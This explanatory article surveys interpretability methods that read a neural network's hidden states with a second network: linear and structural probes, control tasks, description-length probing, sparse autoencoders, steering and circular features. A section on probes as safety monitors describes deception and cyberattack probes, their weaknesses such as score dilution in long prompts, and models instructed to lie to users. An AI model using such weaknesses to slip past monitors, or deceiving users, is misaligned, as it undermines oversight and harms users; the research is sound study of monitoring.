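# Using a Larger Neural Network to Read the Internal Geometry of a Smaller One

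## Hidden states, their geometry, and the idea of reading them with a second network

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The meaning of these numbers comes from training rather than from anyone's choice, so even the people who build a network cannot understand them just by looking. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the numbers represent and what the network does with them.

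One way to interpret a network's hidden states, which are lists of numbers, is to pass them to a second neural network that turns them into something a person can use, such as a yes-or-no answer, a description in words, or an estimate of where hidden states usually fall. In this section, the network under study is the subject network and the second network is the reader. The reader may be a simple formula with a few thousand parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or a language model with more parameters than the subject.

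### From a token to a vector

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector, a list of d numbers, in a learned table. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range for d from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones.

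Each layer then does two jobs. Its attention module (A) brings in information from other token positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (M) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to the vector they took as input, so after ℓ layers the vector at a given position is a sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + A(1) + M(1) + … + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

where h(0) is the vector from the table. This running vector is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of the next token. Because attention moves information between positions, the hidden state at the last word of a question can hold a good deal about the whole question. There are a lot of these vectors: a 32-layer model that processes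 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 of them, one for each layer and position.

An individual number in a hidden state, such as the 512th, generally has no meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. Such a rotation changes the individual numbers but preserves the distances and angles between hidden states, which is a good reason to study those distances and angles.

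### Geometry in three dimensions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes three single-digit numbers i, j and k and outputs their sum. Its hidden state has three entries:

h = (i + j, i + j + k, k)

The output is the middle entry of the hidden state. For the input 1, 2, 3, the hidden state is (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6.

Activation space has one dimension for each entry of the hidden state, so here it is three-dimensional, and each input maps to a point in it. The input 4, 5, 3 maps to (9, 12, 3), a distance of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5, from the first point. The input 2, 1, 3 maps to (3, 6, 3), the same point as the first, so the distance is zero and no reader of any size could determine from the hidden state which of the first two numbers was larger. A property can also have a direction. For example, raising k by one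 moves any point by (0, 1, 1). If each input contains either only zeros and ones or only eights and nines, the points form two clusters with a wide gap between them.

The middle entry of each hidden state always equals the sum of the other two, so the hidden states all lie on a plane and vary in only two dimensions, although the space has three. If the inputs are restricted further, to those with j = 0 and k = i², the points are (0, 0, 0), (1, 2, 1), (2, 6, 4) and (3, 12, 9). These lie along a curve, and i alone determines the position on it. The midpoint of (1, 2, 1) and (3, 12, 9) is (2, 7, 5), which is not on the curve, so averaging two valid hidden states can give one that no permitted input produces.

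Researchers call such a curve or curved surface a manifold. Chung and Abbott (2021) warn in *Neural population geometry* that the field uses the word loosely. Real data are noisy clouds of points with a lower-dimensional shape underneath, and often they are not manifolds in the mathematical sense.

### The subject and the reader

The subject network f processes an input x and produces a hidden state h at some layer and position. The reader network g takes h and returns one of three kinds of output.

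- A label, such as "true" or "false". The standard case is the linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the entries of h.
- A text. In the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one language model turns h into a description and another rebuilds h from the description.
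- A density, meaning an account of which regions of activation space hidden states occupy and how often. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a diffusion model that learns to turn random noise into realistic hidden states, and so captures the density through the samples it draws.

If the reader is a language model whose vectors have a different number of dimensions from the subject's, it also needs an adapter, a learned map from the subject's vector space to its own.

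The reason to make g large is that researchers can then use a language model as a single reader for many questions, asked in ordinary words. A linear probe tests for only one property, which someone must choose beforehand and label examples for, so it doesn't help a researcher who does not yet know what to look for.

There is also structure that weighted sums miss. In the toy network, the hidden state determines whether i + j is even, since its first entry is i + j. But the answer flips each time that entry increases by 1, so no weighted sum with a single cut-off can compute it, though a reader with a few non-linear layers can. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason for using language models as readers: the map from hidden states to sentences may be too complex for a linear function plus a constant.

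The same example shows why a large g is suspect. The toy network only adds and never computes whether a number is even, so if the reader outputs that i + j is even, the reader did that computation. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is computable from a hidden state from one that the hidden state encodes, and high accuracy from a complex probe does not show which of the two is true. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. In a comparison of the two fields' methods, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that a linear decoder may be too limited, while an unconstrained one may carry out computations that no later brain region performs.

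Using a language model as the reader makes this worse because it has its own knowledge. If h encodes the word "Paris", the reader can add that Paris is in France, whether or not the subject had computed that. The reader may also reconstruct the subject's input text from h and answer from that text. Barez and colleagues describe this shortcut as severe and prevalent in existing verbalizers (language models that turn hidden states into words).

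Size may not be the most important property of a reader. The same survey reports that researchers typically start a verbalizer from a copy of the subject, and that this usually works better than starting from a different model. But this comparison concerns how closely the two models are related, and leaves open how well a larger model related to the subject would do.

### Decoding, arrangement and use

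Three findings are easy to confuse, whatever the size of the reader: that some information can be decoded from h, that many hidden states are arranged in a certain way in space, and that the subject uses h in some way.

In the toy network, a probe can read i + j perfectly from the first entry and k from the last. Neither entry affects the output: changing the hidden state from (3, 6, 3) to (50, 6, 50) still gives an output of 6. A probe can even read the sum itself perfectly from these two unused entries by adding them, 3 + 3 = 6.

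A classifier's accuracy also doesn't show how the hidden states are arranged. If pictures of dogs produce one cloud of hidden states and pictures of cats produce another, how easily a flat boundary separates the clouds depends on both their radius and their dimension. Chung and Abbott explain that the two trade off, so small clouds of high dimension can be about as easy to separate as large clouds of low dimension. A map of the clouds also doesn't show what the network does with them. He et al. use geometric measures as a source of hypotheses about the algorithm and leave causal claims to other methods.

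To find out what information in h the subject uses, researchers have to change h and watch the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a 12-layer, 768-dimensional vision transformer that they had trained to count black shapes in an image. They copied hidden states from one image's run into another's, a technique called activation patching. They also read the hidden states with linear probes, which were far smaller than the subject.

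In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those hidden states no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but moving one object's hidden state from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Although a linear probe can miss information stored in non-linear form, the patching suggests that the middle-layer states carry only a rough count, because transplanting the rectangle's hidden state from a three-object image raised the answer from 1 to 2 and never to 3. These results show that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use and do poorly on information it does use. They don't show how often either happens, because the images were synthetic and all the results come from one trained model.

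Another way to change h is to delete information from it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the information a probe has found and checks whether the subject's behaviour changes. In the toy network, a probe reads k from the last entry. Setting that entry to zero changes the state from (3, 6, 3) to (3, 6, 0), but the output is still 6. The state still contains k as the difference between the first two entries. Projecting out that difference as well gives (4.5, 4.5, 0), and the output becomes 4.5. Because a deletion can leave another copy of the information behind, researchers repeat the procedure, fitting a new probe each time. For the same reason, an unchanged output after a deletion is weak evidence that the subject ignores the information.

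### Steering and sparse autoencoders

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state while the subject runs, to change what it does next. The new state is h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A common way to get v is to average the hidden states for examples of one behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtract the average for examples of the opposite behaviour. The weights of a linear probe can also serve as v. If adding v consistently changes the behaviour, the direction has some causal influence on it. But Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector may disturb several features at once, and that a direction found on one task or model may fail on another. Steering can also create states that no input would produce. In the toy network, adding (0, 2, 0) to (3, 6, 3) raises the output to 8, as intended, but it also moves the state off the plane that contains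 every real hidden state.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a shallow network that approximates a hidden state h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. An encoder turns h into a long list z of mostly zeros, and a decoder uses z as the weights in a sum of dictionary directions, which gives the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second, based on the sum of the absolute values of z's entries, pushes most of them to zero. Training uses no labels, so people or language models name each direction afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

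Retraining an SAE from a different random start produces a different dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same. A feature can also fail to activate on an input that fits its pattern. For example, a feature that responds to words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to test whether a linear truth probe relies on the same features as the model it reads. The model was Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter language model instructed to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100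 of both rankings.

Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing those that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%, so the ordering seems more reliable than the size of the difference. The SAE's reconstruction was also imperfect, and its dictionary may have missed some of what the model used.

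### The sizes of readers in practice

Linear probes are tiny compared with the models they read. Researchers have used them and other simple tools to find circles and curves in real activation spaces. Larger readers are less common. One 13-billion-parameter model reads hidden states from a 7-billion-parameter one. GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, explains neurons in GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explains an 8-billion-parameter one. Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about hidden states, typically start as copies of the models they read, so they are the same size. Natural language autoencoders also use whole language models as readers. Other readers include language models that answer questions about points in another model's embedding space, and the diffusion model mentioned above,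 whose subjects include a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

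## Linear probes and the dispute over how powerful a probe should be

The linear probe is the simplest reader in common use, and researchers often judge larger readers by whether they beat it, as in the tests of Patchscopes described later. Researchers have long disagreed about whether stronger probes are better than linear ones. Some want a weak probe, so that its successes reflect the subject network and not the probe, while others want the strongest probe available, so that it misses as little of the network's information as possible.

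### Training and testing a linear probe

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each of its entries, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the score w · h + b into a number between 0 and 1, used as the probability that the property holds. In the toy network of the previous section, the input 1, 2, 3 gives the state (3, 6, 3). A probe with w = (0, 1, 0) and b = −5.5 tests whether the sum is greater than 5. Its score for this state is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. The states that score zero form a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to it.

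*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method under this name. Its version handles many classes by computing softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row of weights per class. To train a probe, a researcher runs the subject on labelled inputs, saves the hidden states at one layer, and adjusts the probe's weights, but not the subject's, to maximize the probability of the correct labels. With two classes, each training step adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w, where y is the label, 1 or 0. The training problem is convex, so it has no poor local solutions.

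The researcher then tests the probe on inputs left out of its training data. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

Alain and Bengio trained probes at successive layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. The largest probe had about 2 million. The probes' error in classifying images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, improving at almost every step. But the layers of an untrained network also helped a probe, cutting its error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. A good score therefore does not show that the subject's training put the information there, and many later studies include an untrained network for comparison.

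### A probe that tests distances

An ordinary linear probe finds a direction in activation space. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) used a linear map to test whether the positions of a sentence's words relative to one another reflect its parse tree, which links words that belong together grammatically. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though it comes right before "was" in the sentence.

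The structural probe is a matrix B that defines a new squared distance between the hidden states of words i and j:

d(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the distances in the tree. The loss for each sentence is the sum of the absolute differences over all pairs of words, divided by the square of the sentence's length so that long sentences do not dominate.

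In the sentence "dogs chase cats", both nouns link to the verb. Suppose the hidden states are (1, 0, 4) for "dogs", (0, 0, 0) for "chase" and (0, 1, 4) for "cats". The third entry marks nouns and puts them closer to each other (squared distance 2) than to the verb (squared distance 17). If B keeps only the first two entries, the points become (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distance is now 1 from each noun to the verb and 2 between the nouns, which matches the tree. The unsquared distance between the nouns is about 1.4, which would not match. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked considerably better in practice.

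To score the probe, they joined each sentence's words into the tree with the smallest total distance and measured the percentage of links that were correct. The best layer of BERT-large, a language model with about 340 million parameters, scored 82.5%. ELMo, an older model with about 94 million, scored 77.0%. Linking each word to the next scored 48.9%, and an untrained network layer on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 59.8%. A full-sized B for these models has about a million entries, but a B that maps the states to 64 dimensions has only 65,536 and worked equally well, as did one that maps them to 128.

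Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a deep network would almost certainly parse more accurately from the same states. They kept the probe linear because they were testing whether one linear map could make the squared distance between two words' states match their distance in the parse tree, for every pair of words in every sentence. A deep parser's success would not establish that. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still uses the method, applying 64-dimensional structural probes to current language models and scoring each grammatical relation separately. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses an extension, the polar probe, which recovers the direction and type of each link.

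### A property that a linear probe cannot read

The truth of a statement such as "Paris is not in Italy" depends on two facts. Let a be 1 if the city is in the named country and 0 otherwise, and let n be 1 if the statement contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The statement is true when exactly one of a and n is 1, an operation called exclusive-or (XOR). Suppose a subject's hidden state is just h = (a, n).

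| Statement | a | n | True? | r₁ = max(0, a + n) | r₂ = max(0, a + n − 1) | r₁ − 2r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Italy | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Italy | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would have to give the two true statements positive scores, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It would also have to give the two false statements negative scores, so b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These two results contradict each other, so no linear probe can classify all four correctly. If all four kinds of statement are equally common, the best a logistic probe can do is output 0.5 every time.

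A two-layer probe, however, can be correct in all four rows. Its hidden layer computes r₁ and r₂, and its output is r₁ − 2r₂.

Another subject might compute the truth value t itself and store it, so that h = (a, n, t). A linear probe can then read t perfectly from the third entry. The two-layer probe is perfect on both subjects, so a researcher cannot use its score to tell which of them has combined the two facts. The main argument for weak probes is that a researcher can tell this from the linear probe's score.

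The linear probe's failure on (a, n) is weaker evidence, though. The subject's next layer could compute what the two-layer probe computes, and the truth of the statement would then affect the output even though no linear probe could find it at this layer. Linear probes can also miss features that lie along curves, which the next section covers.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this worry into a test. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

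1. A word's hidden state usually still contains the identity of the word.
2. With enough capacity and training data, a probe can learn any function of the information it receives.
3. So a strong probe can learn to label words by itself, even if the subject has done nothing to prepare those labels.
4. If the labels are random, nothing the subject has learned about language can help to predict them, so accuracy on random labels measures what the probe can do alone.

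Their linguistic task was to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

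The hidden states came from the first layer above ELMo's word vectors. The weight counts below are calculated from the probes' dimensions and exclude constant terms.

| Probe | Weights | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,080 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 1,069,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 2,069,000 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
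| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 10,690 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 10,690 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probes gained a tenth of a percentage point on real tags and more than 20 points on random ones, so their small advantage on real tags may come from memorisation. The probes in the last two rows have the same number of weights, yet the non-linear one learned far more of the random tags, so capacity depends on more than parameter count.

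Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer.

The trade-off between selectivity and accuracy was worse on a harder task, finding each word's parent in the parse tree. The simplest probe scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6, while one with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and slightly higher on the random one. Choosing the more selective probe therefore meant giving up 3.3 points of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights worked better.

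Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, margins that position cannot explain.

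### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the contrast between a hidden state that encodes a property and a probe that has learned it. In their view, the aim of probing is to estimate how much information hidden states R carry about a property T. Information theory has a measure for this, mutual information:

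I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy, which is its average prediction error in bits, is never smaller than H(T | R). Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe brings that bound closer to the true value. This is why they advise using the best probe available, however complex.

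If the four kinds of city statement are equally common, H(T) is 1 bit. From h = (a, n), the linear probe outputs 0.5 every time, so its error is 1 bit and its bound is 0. The two-layer probe has no error, so its bound is 1 bit, which is correct because a and n together determine whether the statement is true. Anyone who relied on the linear probe would wrongly conclude that the state contains no information about truth.

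The same theory has an awkward consequence. The data-processing inequality states that computing on data cannot add information to it. Since hidden states are computed from the sentence S, they cannot carry more information about a property than S does:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produced identical hidden states in the toy network, but Pimentel and colleagues add that two different sentences will practically never do so in a real model. If every sentence has its own states, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. The states therefore cannot carry less information than the sentence either, so the two carry equal amounts. A perfect probe would find exactly as much grammar in BERT's hidden states as in the raw sentence or a reversible encryption of it.

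Alain and Bengio had made a similar point by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person who needs to spot the lion can use only the photograph. A network's layers put information into a more convenient form, but mutual information does not measure how convenient that form is.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representations, and they recommend studying how easy information is to extract. Their theory is sound, but it addresses a different question from Hewitt and Liang's. It also applies more strongly to larger readers, because a reader powerful enough to reconstruct the input can answer any question that can be answered from the input.

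Their experiments show that a strong probe may reveal little about the subject. They trained multi-layer probes on multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model, in eleven languages, and compared its hidden states with fastText vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. BERT's states gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and the gain was less than 9% of the total uncertainty. They gave more information about grammatical relations in every language, by at most about 12%. Some estimated gains were negative, which is theoretically impossible with perfect probes, so even these probes had not extracted all the information.

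They also object to control tasks. The best possible solution to a control task is a look-up table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise poorly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe reached 74% on random part-of-speech tags, which made it look unselective, yet other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. If word identity is very easy to read from a hidden state, the state contributes to the probe's accuracy on random labels.

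### Charging a probe for its complexity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, allow a large probe but take its complexity into account. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a set of hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe too, so its complexity also counts towards the total number of bits, called the description length.

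One way to measure it, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next block, and they repeat this until the end. With K classes and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y | h)

where the sum runs over all later labels, and p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well makes for a long message. For 1,000 city statements with h = (a, n), a linear probe saves nothing, so the message takes about 1,000 bits. If a two-layer probe works out the rule from the first 50 labels, the message takes little more than 50. The other way, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights directly, at only as much precision as each weight needs.

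Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo tagging experiment with the two-hidden-layer probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective. Sending the tags without using the hidden states would take about 5,100 kilobits. With hidden states from ELMo's first layer, the online code needed 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for random ones, while the accuracies were much closer, at 97.5% and 91.9%. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, 96.3% to 93.7%, but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. Of the ten probe designs tested on these word vectors, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten had a shorter description length for the real tags.

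The variational code also removes units that a probe does not need, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the probe's size in advance. In probes trained on the states of the model's first layer, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each shrank to 55 and 35 units for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random tags.

This is the best compromise of the three for small probes, because it accepts non-linear structure while still measuring how hard that structure is to find. It would be harder to apply to a reader that is itself a pretrained language model. In the online code, Alice and Bob agree on the probe's starting point beforehand, so it doesn't count toward the message length. If that starting point is a network with billions of trained parameters, then nothing it has already learned about language and the world counts either, and a short message might reflect that learning more than the structure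 of the hidden states. Description length also doesn't measure whether the subject uses the information.

### Linear probes as monitors in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work uses probes to monitor deployed models, for example to flag deception or requests for help with cyberattacks. The subject computes its hidden states anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), tens to hundreds of labelled examples are enough to train one. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that the tiny numerical differences between computing set-ups were harmless when the probes read the hidden states of the prompt.

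Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model of unpublished size. The linear version averages the scores of all tokens in a prompt:

f = (1/n) Σ w · h_j

where n is the number of tokens. The average is a weakness in long prompts. Ten tokens that each score 10 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens raise it by only 0.01. Probes trained on short prompts did not carry over well to long ones, and the team's best designs were non-linear probes that look for the most suspicious stretch of text. These matched language models that had read the prompt itself, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model reduced errors further. Google has since deployed probes of this kind, although determined attackers can still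 get past them.

Unfamiliar data is the most common cause of failure. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on one set of mathematics problems (MATH) reached an AUROC of 0.63 on another (GSM8K), with the subject unchanged. Probes that described each hidden state by its similarity to a set of reference examples reached 0.75, recovering some of the lost performance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests worked about as well on later versions of a model, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35°. But on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

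More varied training data can fix some of these problems. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. With standard training, the probes failed on new writing styles and seemed to do worse on larger models. After training on varied styles, they reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen styles for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion model, so the apparent effect of size came from the narrow training data.

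A probe can also accurately track the wrong property. Earlier deception probes had reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, but *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a truth probe can fail completely. If a model answers honestly in every training example, the true answer always matches the answer it gives. More examples of this kind can't show which of the two the probe has learned, and a more powerful probe wouldn't fix the problem. When the model lied to a user who claimed to be a rival, probes trained only on honest contexts scored close to 0 at the final layer, as expected if they tracked the answer given. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.

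### Decodable information that goes unused

Some recent studies find information in a model's hidden states that its answers do not reflect. *Legible Failures* (2026) examines cases in which a model loses track of which entity in a prompt goes with which obligation. Linear probes often detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, including on new vocabulary. When a probe's reading disagreed with the model's output, steering the model towards that reading raised accuracy in all eight models tested, without access to the correct answers. Because steering changed the model's behaviour, this result is stronger evidence than a probe score alone.

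In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared linear probes with the answers of six base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and of their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. The probes have only a few thousand weights. Laubrock's main measure is d′, and the AUROCs given here are converted from it.

One task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. For short chat messages, the probes had a median AUROC of about 0.83, while many of the models' answers were close to chance or below it. But a classifier that used only word frequencies reached about 0.89, so the probes' success is little evidence of what the models had worked out, as the data-processing argument would suggest. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper text to the chat messages, Gemma 3's probes had an AUROC of about 0.37, which means they tended to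 rank human and AI messages in the wrong order.

The other main task used 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Linear probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models. Two of those models also answered perfectly, but OLMo 2 7B's answers scored only about 0.71, and Apertus 1.5 8B's about 0.27. Both answered "False" to almost every statement, and Apertus usually gave "False" a higher probability for true statements than for false ones. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised both scores to 0.99 or higher.

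Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth but misread it. The probe scores support a slightly weaker claim. Each statement's truth value is the XOR of a and n from the earlier example, but every statement in this set contains "not", so n is always 1 and the truth value is the opposite of a. A linear probe trained on the set can therefore score perfectly using a alone, even if the model never combined a with n.

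Another of Laubrock's tests suggests this is what happened. Probes trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated ones backwards in both base models, scoring about 0.18 in OLMo 2 and 0.16 in Apertus. The direction these probes found probably represented whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the negation. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe scored 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 0.98 in Apertus, so Apertus at least seems to have gained a direction for truth that covers both kinds of statement.

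Laubrock also patched hidden states between versions of the same model. Copying the states at the statement's words from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model, at layer 12 of 32, transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, the same patch transferred at most 23%, and the improvement came mainly from the positions after the statement. A linear probe at the end of the prompt had read the base OLMo 2's own states perfectly, but patching evidently supplied the information in a form the model could use.

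## Circles and curves in activation space

Ordinary linear probes look for single directions in activation space. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split into two claims in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The first is that every concept in a language model lies along a single line, and the second is that a hidden state is a sum of a few of these one-dimensional pieces. Engels and colleagues dispute only the first, because some concepts seem to need two or more dimensions at once. They define a feature as two-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A circle meets this definition because one coordinate of a point on it limits the other to at most two values, while latitude and longitude don't because they can vary independently.

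### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network stores the day of the week in two dimensions and places day k, from Monday (0) to Sunday (6), on a circle of radius 1:

h(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) gives Monday a score of 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, and every other day a negative score. A cut-off at 0.8 therefore picks out Monday without error, and by symmetry a similar classifier can pick out any other day. Such classifiers would be just as accurate if the days were in a random order around the circle, or if each had its own dimension, so their accuracy can't show whether the days form a ring in calendar order.

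A linear classifier in this plane cannot separate days 0, 2, 4 and 6 from days 1, 3 and 5. Its boundary is a straight line, which crosses the circle at most twice, so it can only cut off one unbroken run of days. Separating these two groups would take six crossings, because the correct label changes six times around the circle.

A linear probe can separate even-numbered days from odd-numbered ones if the network also stores each day k at three times the angle, 6πk/7, in two further dimensions. One weighted sum of the new coordinates equals cos(6π(k − 3)/7), which is negative for days 0, 2, 4 and 6 and positive for days 1, 3 and 5. The properties a linear probe can read from a curve therefore depend on how the curve bends through extra dimensions.

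The circle also gives two ways to measure how far apart two days are.

| Days apart | Distance along the circle | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 1.95 |

Only the distance along the circle grows in proportion to the number of days between two points. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre and far from every day, so steering along that line would move the activation off the circle.

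### Days and months in language models

Engels and colleagues found real circles of this kind with sparse autoencoders. They grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt hidden states from one group at a time, and plotted the results using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which points vary most. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in calendar order.

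They then gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, they reduced the hidden state at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the day's point on a circle. Not counting the PCA step, this map has ten weights, while the models it reads have 7 and 8 billion. They then changed the hidden state so that the map placed it at another day's point, and set the rest of the state to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire state with one from a prompt about the other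 day.

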